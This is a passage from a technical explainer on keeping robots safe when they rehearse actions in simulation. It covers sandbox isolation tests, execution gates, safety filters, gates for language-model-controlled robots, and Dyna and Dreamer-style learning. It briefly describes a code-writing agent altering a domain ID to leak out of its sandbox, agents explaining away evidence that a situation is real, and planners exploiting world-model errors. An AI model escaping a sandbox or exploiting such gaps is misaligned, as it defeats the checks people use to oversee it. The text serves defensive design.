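Only some robots would search for a way around obstacles as the models did. The corridor robot's consequence engine does not represent whether it is in a simulation, and the cross-entropy method will not look for another network if its first one is blocked. With programs like these, any leak would be accidental, so separate domains with a mock driver may be enough. A language model that writes and runs its own code, however, can change a domain ID as easily as a developer can, so it needs barriers that it has no permission to alter, such as a firewall on another computer or a missing cable.

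Telling such an agent that it is only rehearsing creates a further problem. A rehearsal should include risky actions so that the planner can find out that they fail, which gives an agent that believes it is in a simulation a good reason to try driving towards the stairs. If the statement is false, the robot may go down them, and the September results suggest that the agent could explain away evidence that its situation is real. Designers should instead give the agent an instruction that is safe either way, such as a speed limit near people, whenever the rehearsal can still serve its purpose.

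People have less time to intervene with a robot than with a software agent. The software agents' runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to read an alert and stop them. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm in a tenth of a second. A person alerted by a monitor would react too late, so the barrier has to block the command itself.

In other respects a robot is easier to isolate than a computer with internet access, which can reach millions of systems. Commands reach the robot's motors through a few cables or wireless links that engineers can identify. Its joint sensors can also directly reveal a leak. If the live controller is holding the arm still and the real joints start to follow the rehearsed movement, the rehearsal has reached the motors, whatever the software reports. Cutting motor power would be the surest barrier, but it is practical only for a robot that can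 rest safely while it rehearses. A robot carrying a tray or driving along a corridor has to keep its live controller connected.

### Testing that the sandbox is closed

It is better to test a sandbox by deliberately sending something harmless through each path and checking whether it arrives than by waiting for something to go wrong. In Anthropic's July review, only 6 of 141,006 runs led to an incident, about 1 in 23,500, so a team could have watched thousands of runs without suspecting that a path was open.

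| Path | Test | Result if the sandbox is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | With motor power off, command the wrist to turn by 0.123 radians from inside the sandbox | A recorder on the real motor connection logs no such command |
| Live readings | Publish an impossible joint angle from inside the sandbox | The live state estimate does not change |
| Clock time | Publish a time of 1.2 seconds, then pause the simulated clock | Live nodes keep the correct time, and their safety timers still expire |
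| Computing time | Run the largest rehearsal for ten minutes while the live controller holds the arm still | The longest gap between live commands stays within its limit |
| Outside services | Try to contact a test server that belongs to the team | The server's log stays empty |
| Leftover state | Leave a marked file and a marked object behind in one run | The next run starts without them |

An empty log may only mean that the recorder is broken, so the team should first send the same wrist command from the live side and check that the recorder logs it. According to a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, the standard ROS 2 command for listing topics shows only those visible to the user's own session, so a short list inside the sandbox does not prove that the sandbox is isolated.

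The tests should cover the intended setup and also mistakes, such as starting the simulator without a domain ID, setting the driver flag to the wrong value, or restarting the bridge in the middle of a run. After each mistake, the rehearsal should either fail to start or start without any connection to the robot.

Some leaks appear only occasionally, for example when two programs start in an unusual order. If a leak occurs in 1% of starts, ten test starts will miss it 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 300. A script can restart the system 300 times overnight with the motor power off.

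If an AI agent will run inside the sandbox, the team should also let the agent look for gaps in it. Anthropic asks testers to have the model review the configuration and then try to get out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The testers tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

A robot that rehearses twice a second cannot repeat all these tests before every run. The team should run the full set after each change to the software, network or hardware, and a shorter version each time the robot starts up. During operation, a small program outside the sandbox can keep checking that only the live controller is publishing motor commands, that nothing is publishing /clock on the live domain, and that the gaps between commands are short enough. If a check fails, the program should cut the rehearsal's connections and shut the rehearsal down.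 The live controller then has to bring the robot to a safe stop without any predictions, so the team should test that too.

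## Deciding when a rehearsed action may be carried out

By the time a rehearsed action reaches the execution gate, the prediction behind it is slightly out of date and may contain errors from the simulator and the search. The gate should therefore make four checks of its own, and send the action back to the planner if any of them fails:

1. Is the robot still in the state from which the rehearsal started, and is its information about the surroundings recent?
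2. Does every command stay within fixed limits on force, speed and workspace?
3. Is the predicted margin larger than the measured prediction error, plus anything that may have changed since?
4. Could the robot still stop safely at every point of the movement?

### Current state and fixed limits

Narendra, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *CSymPlan*, describe a planning system for a seven-jointed Franka arm that makes the first check explicit. The arm needs a motor command every millisecond, but planning takes 153 milliseconds on average. The planner therefore works ahead and stores short commands in a buffer, each with the position x̂ and velocity v̂ from which it should start. Just before a command runs, the program tests whether

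‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε_x and ‖v − v̂‖ ≤ ε_v,

where x and v are the measured values and ε_x and ε_v are tolerances. If either test fails, the program discards the command and requests a new one. Velocity needs its own test because an arm in the right place but moving the wrong way will soon be somewhere else.

These tests cover only the arm. A cup may move while the arm stays still, so the gate should also reject a rehearsal based on old camera data. In CSymPlan's trials on the real arm, the obstacle map was 78 milliseconds old on average when planning began, and 139 milliseconds old at the 95th percentile.

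The fixed limits in the second check should not depend on the simulator, so that a wrong prediction cannot weaken them. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running many kinds of robot. Before sending any command, its SafetyGuard component checks joint angles, workspace, speed, acceleration, duration and the state of the emergency stop. It also rejects "not a number", a value that faulty calculations produce. A rule that blocks any speed above 0.5 m/s would let this value through, because computers treat any "greater than" comparison with it as false.

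Force limits belong in the robot's own controller, which can react to a measured force within milliseconds. PhyAgentOS leaves final authority with that controller, and the robot's torque limits, collision detection and emergency stop keep working if the higher-level software fails.

If a command exceeds a limit, the gate can reject it or trim it to the permitted value. Trimming produces a movement the robot has not rehearsed. For example, an arm that would get past a closing door at 0.5 m/s may arrive after the gap has closed if it is slowed to 0.3 m/s. The gate should normally reject the command and have the planner rehearse a version within the limit.

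### A predicted clearance of 50 mm

Suppose an arm is about to carry a cup past a box, and the simulation predicts a clearance of 50 mm. To judge whether that is enough, the team needs to know how much the simulator overestimates clearance. It has replayed 99 similar recorded movements in the simulator and sorted the overestimates from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 22 mm. If the new movement comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, there is at least a 95% chance that its overestimate will be 22 mm or less. To meet that condition, the recorded movements must be ones the planner chose.

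An allowance equal to the average overestimate would be too small for many movements. On CSymPlan's arm, the distance between the intended and measured positions averaged 16 mm but reached 60 mm.

The box may also have moved since the camera last recorded it. With CSymPlan's average times, the map is 78 milliseconds old and planning takes another 153. Suppose the gate approves only the next 100 milliseconds of movement and then checks again. The total is 331 milliseconds. If someone could be pushing the box at 50 mm per second, it may have moved 17 mm, which leaves

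50 − 22 − 17 = 11 mm,

and the gate approves the action. With the 95th-percentile times of 139 and 410 milliseconds, the total is 649 milliseconds and the box may have moved 32 mm. The result is then −4 mm, and the gate refuses the same action because the rehearsal took too long. If the obstacle is a person's hand moving at 500 mm per second, it may have moved 166 mm even with the average times. No clearance near 50 mm is enough, and the robot has to rehearse faster, predict the hand's movement or keep further away.

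The fourth check, whether the robot can stop, depends on what it is carrying. By the rough calculation, the PR2's pepper mill tips at about 2.65 m/s², which limits braking as well as acceleration. If the robot takes 50 milliseconds to react and then brakes as hard as the mill allows, it needs 85 mm to stop from its fast speed of 0.55 m/s and 32 mm from its slow speed of 0.30 m/s. If an obstacle is 50 mm ahead, the robot can stop without hitting it or toppling the mill only at the slow speed. The planner can find such problems by simulating a stop from several points along each rollout.

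### Comparing the movement with the prediction

Once the robot moves, the gate can compare the rollout with the sensor readings. If the cup should be 120 mm from the shelf after half a second but is only 80 mm away, the rehearsal no longer matches what is happening, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The tolerance should grow along the rollout, as prediction errors do. In the example, a fixed tolerance of 22 mm would miss a slip of 15 mm in the first tenth of a second, when the normal error might be 3 mm. The tolerance also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If the robot makes 100 independent comparisons during a movement, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 99.4% chance of stopping for no reason. The team can avoid this by setting the tolerance from whole recorded movements, so that in 95% of them the error never exceeds it.

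When the readings diverge, the robot can hold its position, plan again from the new state or stop the task. In each trial, CSymPlan's real arm made an average of 11.5 planning requests and rejected an average of one outdated command. In a maze with moving walls, the averages rose to 18.7 requests and 2.1 rejections. When the buffer was empty, the arm held the last approved position. That is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, but not if an obstacle is moving towards it.

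Planning again corrects the starting state but doesn't change the simulator. If the floor is more slippery than in the simulator, the next rollout will contain the same mistake. So after a divergence, the gate should also increase its error allowance.

A movement can match its predicted path and still fail. Liu and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes on empty air while the arm's controller reports that it followed its path. PhyAgentOS therefore uses a separate program to check images from before and after the action against the goal, and return success, failure or a request to plan again. The program needs the earlier image because success often depends on what changed, and a final image of a cup on a table can't show whether the robot put it there.

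### A fallback that is always available

A robot that stops when a check fails must verify beforehand that stopping will work. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, bases the whole decision to act on this requirement. It lets a complex controller drive the robot only while a simple, trusted fallback controller could still take over and keep the robot safe.

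*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states the same idea mathematically, following earlier work by Gurriet and colleagues. F is the set of failure states, such as collisions, and T is a set of safe resting states that the robot never leaves under the fallback controller. A state is recoverable if running the fallback from that state keeps the robot out of F for H steps and leaves it in T. The filter accepts an action only if the next state is recoverable, and otherwise hands control to the fallback.

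For example, a wheeled robot driving towards a wall at 0.5 m/s needs 125 mm to stop if it can brake at 1 m/s². Each action lasts 0.1 seconds and takes it 50 mm closer. At 200 mm from the wall, the filter accepts another step because 150 mm will remain. At 150 mm, it rejects the next step because only 100 mm would remain, so the robot falls back to braking and stops 25 mm from the wall.

If the robot brakes from a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states. In a recoverable state, the simulated braking path is free of collisions and ends at rest. After one step of braking, the robot is at the second point of that path. The rest of the path is still free of collisions, and one more step at rest completes it. The new state is therefore recoverable too, and the same argument applies to each later step.

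The guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a recoverable state and the model predicts both the next action and the braking correctly. On a wet floor that allowed braking at only 0.7 m/s², the robot would need 179 mm to stop and would hit the wall from 150 mm away, so the team should assume the weakest braking it expects. Standing still must also be safe, which it is not in the path of a forklift truck or for a two-legged robot in mid-step. The guarantee covers only the failures in F, so if F lists only collisions, the guarantee does not cover a toppled pepper mill.

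This design makes rehearsal easier because the simulator only has to predict one step of the complicated plan and then a simple stop, which it can probably predict better than a whole grasp.

A predictive safety filter searches for an escape instead of relying on a fixed one. If the planner proposes the action û, the filter looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that keeps every predicted state safe and ends in T, and among these it chooses the one that minimizes

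‖u₀ − û‖².

The robot carries out u₀, and the filter repeats the search. If û is safe, u₀ equals û. Near the wall, the filter might steer slightly to the left where the Simplex design would brake, so it interferes less with the task. If the model is exact and the first search succeeds, the rest of that plan, followed by a resting action, is always a valid answer to the next search. The robot can also use this plan if a search doesn't finish in time.

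Real models are not exact, and Narendra and colleagues point out that ordinary predictive control does not by itself guarantee safety under disturbances. It needs additions such as a set of resting states where the robot can provably remain safe, and tighter limits in the plan than the real ones. If disturbances can add up to 5 mm of error per step, for example, the filter might require 5 mm of extra clearance at the first step, 10 mm at the second and 15 mm at the third. The guarantee then holds only for disturbances up to that size.

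### Filters that work on learned states

These filters need equations of motion and a list of failure states, which are rarely available for a towel or a half-hidden cup. Latent safety filters apply the same logic to the compressed states of a world model. *AnySafe* (2025) describes such a filter as having two learned parts: a value that measures how close the robot is to a failure it can't avoid, and a policy that steers away from failure. If the predicted next state's value is above a threshold, the planner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. In AnySafe, a user can specify what the robot should avoid by supplying an image while it is operating.

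The encoder can make such a filter reject safe actions unnecessarily. If the encoder discards the position of a small block, a safe push and a push into the block may have the same compressed state, and the filter has to treat them alike. Mootz and colleagues group similar states and actions into cells and measure the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe actions to reject every unsafe action in the data. They also compared three designs in a navigation task with a rolling ball. The best design added a second encoder, trained only on safety labels, and left the world model unchanged. Its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

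All three designs had the same limit, δ, on the probability of accepting an unsafe action. To enforce it, the team scores n unsafe actions that it kept out of training, where a high score means danger. It sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, with k = δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 unsafe actions and δ = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-smallest score, and the filter accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most 5%. The limit holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier refuses more safe actions.

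The 5% limit applies to each unsafe proposal, so the chance that at least one gets through can be much higher when the planner makes many. If the planner makes 20 independent unsafe proposals and the filter misses each with 5% probability, at least one gets through 64% of the time. The limit also depends on new proposals resembling those used to set the threshold, and a planner that searches for the world model's errors may produce proposals that don't.

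The world model may also be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026, *When World Models Lie*) simulated a car crossing a patch of ground where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Filters that relied on warning signals such as disagreement between several models let the car hit an obstacle, because those signals stayed low. Cao and Bansal's filter compares the compressed state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. When the error grows, it considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the one with the worst value. On the fast patch, this filter steered the car away early enough to avoid the obstacle.

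The width of this range adjusts itself. The filter starts by covering, say, 90% of past errors, so the share it leaves out is α₁ = 0.1. After each step it computes

α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where α is the target of 0.1, λ sets the speed of adjustment and miss_t is 1 if the latest error fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next range covers 94.5% of past errors. A step without a miss raises it only to 0.105.

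Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often errors fall outside the range, but this is weaker than a guarantee against collisions. One term in the limit shrinks as the number of steps grows. With the settings above, it allows an extra 19 percentage points of misses after 100 steps and 1.9 after 1,000, so the limit gives a short task little protection. The filter also caps the range using earlier recordings, and the proof assumes that the new run is statistically like them. The proof does not cover a slippery floor if those recordings contain none. Judging by the simulated car, the filter may still help there, but it can react only after the first wrong prediction.

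### Gates for robots that language models control

A robot can put a phone into a bowl of water without colliding with anything. Limits on speed and clearance do not prevent this, because the harm depends on what the objects are. The problem has become more pressing in 2026, as general-purpose AI models have begun to control robot arms directly.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts three gates around such a model. The first reviews the task, the second each action, and the third irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper, just before they happen. The third gate is needed because an approval given at the start of a long movement may be out of date by the time the robot lets go. At each gate, a fast AI model uses the current camera images to score the proposal for safety. Each approval covers only the task, action or step under review.

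OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused harm or a clear risk of harm in 11.2% of 276 simulated runs without the gates and in none with them. Each model also attempted 13 tasks on a real robot arm. Four models caused harm in two to five runs each without the gates and in none with them. The gates reduced Grok 4.7's harmful runs from ten to five. Some of its harm came from unstable movements, and it hit the table and a camera. In simulation, the gates lengthened the average run for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from 245 to 249 seconds.

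Some of this safety came from leaving tasks undone. With the gates, each of the four models completed 11 of the 13 tasks on the real arm. All four failed to complete the same two tasks, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. The third gate covers only gripper openings and pouring, so it does not catch other hazards that arise in the middle of a long movement.

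Safety conditions can also be written down before the robot starts. In Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues' *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model lists the hazards in a command, and fixed rules then determine whether the command is authorized, rejected or sent back to the user for missing information. An authorized command receives a contract with three kinds of condition. For a cup of hot coffee, these might be that the cup stays upright throughout, that the robot lets go only when someone is holding the cup, and that it halts if a child comes near. A program rehearses the plan symbolically, tracking facts without simulating physics, and checks the contract at every step. The same conditions apply during execution, and the planner cannot override a halt caused by a violation.

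On a benchmark of 230 commands, the system authorized none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones, but it asked for clarification in only 28% of the ambiguous cases. Two earlier systems based on prewritten constraints authorized 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o on its own authorized none of the unsafe commands but only 43 of the safe ones. However, the benchmark tested only the screening of commands. Obi and colleagues describe the contract checks on a real robot only in general terms, so the benefit of these checks during execution remains largely unmeasured.

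*Agentic RSR* shows how well a successful rehearsal predicts success on a real robot when the robot measures its surroundings again. An AI agent develops a program in a simulated reconstruction of the scene, then takes the program and its notes on what worked to the real robot. There it must locate every object again from new images instead of reusing the simulated coordinates. A separate check on the robot blocks actions outside the permitted workspace or with the wrong camera calibration. Of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the robot. With ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the share that carries over runs from about 44% to 97%. Success in simulation was therefore a good reason to try a task on the robot, but not to leave the robot unsupervised.

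### What no violations in 30 trials shows

In CSymPlan's trials on the real arm, 27 of 30 succeeded, 3 ended in a safe stop and none violated a safety limit. In one of the three stops, a map update left no action that the system could prove safe. The other two happened in the maze with moving walls.

To see how much this shows, suppose the true probability of a violation is p and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this equal to 0.05, so

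p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 30, p is 9.5%. A robot that violated a limit in one trial out of eleven on average would have about a 6% chance of completing 30 trials without a violation. For larger n, 3/n is a good approximation of p. The table applies the formula to the results in this section that had no failures.

| Test | Failures | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan, real arm | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
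| CSymPlan, simulation | 0 of 150 | 2.0% |
| LEASH, each of four models on the real arm | 0 of 13 | 20.6% |
| LEASH with GPT-6 Astra, simulation | 0 of 276 | 1.1% |
| Safety contracts, unsafe commands authorized | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |

Some of these limits are too low. The 276 runs are 92 tasks repeated three times, and repeats of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Counting each task once raises the limit to 3.2%. Ten of CSymPlan's 30 trials were fast reaching movements without moving obstacles, and the limit for the other 20, in which the surroundings changed, is 13.9%. Narendra and colleagues also call the trials "representative", and the formula applies only if nobody selected them after seeing the results.

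A violation rate of 9.5% would be unacceptable in a kitchen, where a robot may make hundreds of movements a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. Establishing very low rates through trials alone is impractical, so proofs and independent limits are worth having.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

People can make the final decision, as they did for two drives by the Mars rover Perseverance. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. The models used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and placed the waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified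 more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that human planners reviewed the routes and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which the AI had not seen, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely. Sand can end a mission, as it did when the rover Spirit got stuck in 2009. NASA says the simulation ensured that the commands were compatible with the flight software, while Anthropic writes that it also checked the rover's predicted positions and looked for hazards.

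The rehearsal took place on Earth, and a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover. That delay would make a rehearsal useless for a robot working beside a person, but rocks on Mars hardly move in that time. Perseverance can also steer around obstacles between waypoints with its own navigation system, so the drives did not depend on the plan alone. Two successful drives are weak evidence about the failure rate of AI-planned routes (the formula gives an upper limit of 78%), and because humans had changed the routes, the drives did not test the AI's unaided planning.

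### Proof, rehearsal and simple limits

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about robot safety into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical evidence. A rehearsal tests one predicted future, or a few if the planner varies friction and mass, whereas a proof covers every future within stated bounds.

CSymPlan builds such a proof by first dividing the positions and velocities of the arm's tip into a grid of cells. For each cell and each possible acceleration, it computes every cell the tip could reach under the largest expected disturbance. Working backwards from the goal, it keeps only the cells from which some action always leads to a safe cell nearer the goal. The method accounts for every disturbance within the assumed bounds, including one that causes a collision and that a planner trying 9,000 action sequences may miss.

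The proof still depends on a model. It holds if the obstacle map is right, the disturbances stay within the bounds and the motors produce nearly the intended acceleration. It also covers only the tip of the arm, so the elbow could still hit a shelf. Grids grow too quickly with each added joint to include all seven, and Kim and colleagues find little formal support for long tasks with much physical contact. Rehearsal is often the only way to predict the outcome of grasping an object or folding a towel.

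Narendra and colleagues compared several methods in the same simulated tasks. Two of them, predictive control and MPPI, are forms of rehearsal because they choose actions by predicting the results. Another, a barrier filter, is a reactive limit that changes a command only as much as needed to keep the arm away from obstacles.

| Method | Success | Violations | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
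| CSymPlan (proof) | 94% | 0% | 155 ms |
| Predictive control | 91% | 3.3% | 38 ms |
| MPPI | 88% | 5.3% | 22 ms |
| Barrier filter (reactive) | 83% | 1.3% | 3.1 ms |

If each method ran the same 150 trials as CSymPlan, there were 0, 5, 8 and 2 violations. Chance could easily explain the difference between the proof and the reactive filter, but probably not the one between the proof and MPPI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rehearsal, because MPPI penalized collisions heavily instead of forbidding them, and a separate gate might have blocked some of its bad choices.

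The reactive filter was nearly as safe as the proof and fifty times faster, but it completed fewer tasks because it considers only the next moment and can get stuck in a maze. It also cannot predict that a mill will topple. But it depends on little more than the measured distance to an obstacle, and it keeps working when the rehearsal is late or wrong.

A robot that handles objects near people should always run reactive limits on force, speed and distance, in a program the planner can't change. The team should also prove that the fallback controller works, which is usually feasible because stopping is simple. The robot can then use rehearsal to choose among the actions that these two layers permit. If a rehearsal wrongly predicts that a cup will stay in the gripper, the robot may still drop it, but it should be moving slowly and not be near anyone's hand when it does.

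## How imagined experience and tampering change the real controller

Even when a sandbox stops every simulated command from reaching the motors, rehearsals can change how the robot moves if it learns from them. A learning program adjusts the controller to suit what the simulator predicts, and the adjusted controller drives the real motors. If the simulator wrongly predicted that a certain grasp would succeed, the robot may keep attempting that grasp for months. Someone can also cause such mistakes on purpose by altering the simulator or the rule that scores its predictions.

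### Dyna

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a family of programs that learn by trial and error, alternately in the world and in a learned model of it. One version, Dyna-Q, stores a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward if the robot takes a in s. It repeats these steps:

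1. The robot takes an action, usually the one with the highest value, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. The program updates Q(s, a) from this real experience.
3. It updates the world model with the same experience.
4. It picks an earlier state and an action, asks the model for the reward and next state, and updates Q as if the robot had really experienced them. It does this N times before the next real action.

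Both kinds of update use the same formula:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the value moves towards the new estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

The robot acts on what it sees without running a simulation in between. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes Dyna's execution as "fully reactive" and its learned models as "ofttimes incorrect". The corridor robot's engine discarded its predictions every half second, so a wrong one did not last long, but in Dyna a wrong prediction's effect on Q remains after the rollout ends.

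### How one wrong reward spreads

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with four positions, with a glass wall to the left of position 1 and a charger to the right of position 4. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Driving into the wall earns nothing and leaves the robot at position 1. The world model predicts all of this correctly except for the wall. It predicts that driving left from position 1 leads to a second charger with a reward of 2.

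With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first imagined update gives driving left from position 1 a value of 2. The next gives driving left from position 2 a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and so on down the corridor.

| Position | Left, correct | Right, correct | Left, with the error | Right, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (by the wall) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
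| 4 (by the charger) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.00 |

The model is wrong about only one of eight actions, but seven of the eight values are now wrong, and the robot drives left from every position. Even when it is right next to the charger, it turns around and drives toward the glass.

Hitting the glass only lowers the value of driving left from 2 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the real reward is 0 but the robot is still at position 1, where the highest value is 2. If the model has not changed, the next imagined update raises the value back to 2. Even if the model is corrected immediately, it takes ten rounds of updates to all eight values to make them right again.

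### Values that no experience can correct

The model can mislead the robot even if it predicts every reward correctly. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) shows how, using BorderWorld, a simulated grid whose border the agent cannot enter. Moving west lowers the agent's x-coordinate by 1 almost everywhere. A neural network is likely to extend this pattern to the squares beside the border and predict that the agent will move into the border.

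The program then has to use a value for a state the agent has never visited. That value is essentially arbitrary, because it depends on how the programmer initialised Q and how the network generalises. If unvisited states start with high values, a common way to encourage exploration, the agent may prefer moving towards the border to moving towards the goal. It can never enter the border, so it can't find out that the value is wrong. Aminmansour and colleagues call these hallucinated values. They can also occur in states that are reachable but rarely visited.

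Their remedy is to run the model backwards. Starting from a state the agent really visited, the model predicts which earlier state and action could have led there. The program then updates the value of that imagined state towards the value of the real one. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent came out of the border, the border square gets a wrong value, but this does little harm because the agent never goes there. The method coped with an imperfect model in BorderWorld and in three standard test problems, while the versions that updated real states towards imagined ones had trouble.

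The remedy would not fully protect the corridor robot, because its updates still include predicted rewards, and the reward was wrong in that case. A backward model also depends on how the robot behaved while collecting data. If two positions lead to the same place, the model favours the one the robot visited more often.

Aminmansour and colleagues also cite a more cautious proposal by van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) to use forward simulation only to choose the next action and not to update values, so that the system rehearses internally without learning from the rehearsal.

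### Dreamer, and robots that learned in hours

Dreamer replaces Dyna-Q's table with neural networks and its single imagined steps with longer rollouts. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, ran it on four real robots without any engineered simulator. It works as follows:

1. The live controller, called the actor, drives the robot, and the program stores the sensor readings, actions and rewards.
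2. The world model learns from these recordings to compress the readings into a state, predict the next state and predict the reward.
3. Starting from recorded states, the actor runs through thousands of imagined rollouts of 16 steps each.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward that follows each imagined state.
5. The program adjusts the actor to earn more imagined reward, and the new actor drives the robot.

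At each step t of a rollout, the critic's training target is

V_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ) v(s_(t+1)) + λ V_(t+1)],

where r_t is the predicted reward, v is the critic's own estimate, and λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets. At the last step, the target is simply v. The critic is needed because 16 steps is a short time: 0.8 seconds for the walking robot, which received 20 commands a second, and 8 seconds for an arm that received two. Everything in the formula is a prediction, so an error in the reward network or the critic can spread much as it did in the corridor.

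Training the actor and critic does not change the world model, because otherwise the program could raise the predicted rewards by making the model more optimistic. The actor can still learn to exploit errors already in the model, as a planner can.

In the 2022 DayDreamer experiments, a four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over in 5 minutes, stand up about 20 minutes later and walk after about an hour. When the researchers began pushing it with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand light pushes or get back up quickly. Within 8 hours, a robot arm learned to move 2.5 balls a minute between two bins, approaching the speed of a person with a joystick. Two methods that learned without a world model only picked balls up and dropped them back into the same bin. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats DayDreamer as an early demonstration that learning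 from imagined rollouts can move from simulation to physical machines.

The robots could correct their models because they kept acting in the real world. If the actor learned to exploit an error in the model, the robot carried out the bad action, and the failure became training data. This requires a robot and surroundings that can tolerate failures. The walking robot fell repeatedly, and Wu and colleagues filtered its commands to protect the motors.

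### Current gains from imagined data

Many current systems start with a controller trained on human demonstrations and improve it with a world model. GeniWorld, from Tsinghua University, Tencent and other institutions, generates videos of a robot at work in new scenes, which serve as extra training data. 钟 (2026) reports in *清华腾讯港科大联合发布可交互世界模型GeniWorld，机器人真机成功率提至69%* that the researchers tested it on a real two-armed robot with four tasks, including folding a towel and opening a drawer. The controller, π0, learned each task from only 25 demonstrations. Adding the generated data raised its success rate in difficult conditions, such as new objects, layouts and lighting, from 40.8% to 69.0%.

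Learning to predict can also help a controller that never uses the predictions to choose an action. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a controller had to predict future images in compressed form during training. This raised its success rate from 73.6% to 76.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that changes conditions such as the camera angle and lighting. The lower figure is for the same network trained without the prediction task, so the gain does not come from a larger network.

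### ActEffect

ActEffect uses a world model to train the controller, then removes the world model before the robot starts work. The Chinese robotics company Guangxiang Technology (光象科技) and Li Shengbo's group at Tsinghua University released ActEffect on 25 August 2026.

*这个世界模型训练完就“退场”，机器人反而更能干了* (金, 2026) describes a training method in which the controller proposes three complete movements for each recorded situation: a first guess, a rough plan and a refined version of that plan. The world model predicts the scene after each movement as compressed image features instead of video. It receives the image and the movement but not the written instruction, because a pushed cup moves the same way whatever the push is for. The program then compares the three predictions with what happened in the recording. It rewards the controller when the refined plan comes closer to the real outcome than the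 rough plan, and the rough plan closer than the first guess. A further rule stops the controller from improving this ranking by making the poorer proposals worse.

ActEffect succeeded in 98.8% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 80.3% on LIBERO-Plus. On RoboCasa-GR1, in which a simulated humanoid performs 24 tasks with two hands, it succeeded in 67.5% of 1,200 trials, 9.2 percentage points more than the next-best system. Feedback from the world model cut the failure rate on LIBERO from 3.0% to 1.2%, though the test was already nearly solved without it.

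On LIBERO-Plus, ActEffect scored 29 points higher than Fast-WAM, which scored only 51.5%. The plain controller in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* scored 71.8%, so ActEffect's method probably helps much less than the 29-point gap suggests.

All these results come from simulation. The company's Phi-Bot X1 robot worked for 21.5 hours without an error at an exhibition, but 金 credits this record to the whole industrial system and says the new model still has to be proven on real production lines. The company's chief scientist similarly says in 智东西's *世界模型不只预测未来，机器人开始争夺“干预世界”的能力* (2026) that benchmark results need confirmation on real robots.

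The main advantage of removing the world model is speed. The controller computes its action in a single pass, without simulating or comparing alternatives, so a factory with hundreds of robots does not need extra processors for rehearsal. Since neither the planner nor the world model is present during operation, the planner also can't exploit the model then. *World Tokens* (2026) describes another system that discards its world model after training and runs almost as fast as an ordinary controller.

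The robot gives up the check on the particular action it is about to take. ActEffect cannot use a world model during operation to choose among several proposals, an approach that helped the robot controller in Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments. It also produces no rollout for the execution gate to compare with the sensor readings. If the world model was wrong about slippery cups during training, that mistake may now be part of the controller's weights, where an engineer cannot look it up. Comparing predictions with real recordings limits this risk, but the recordings show only what followed the demonstrated movement, not what would have followed the controller's own proposals.

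### A world model with a hidden fault

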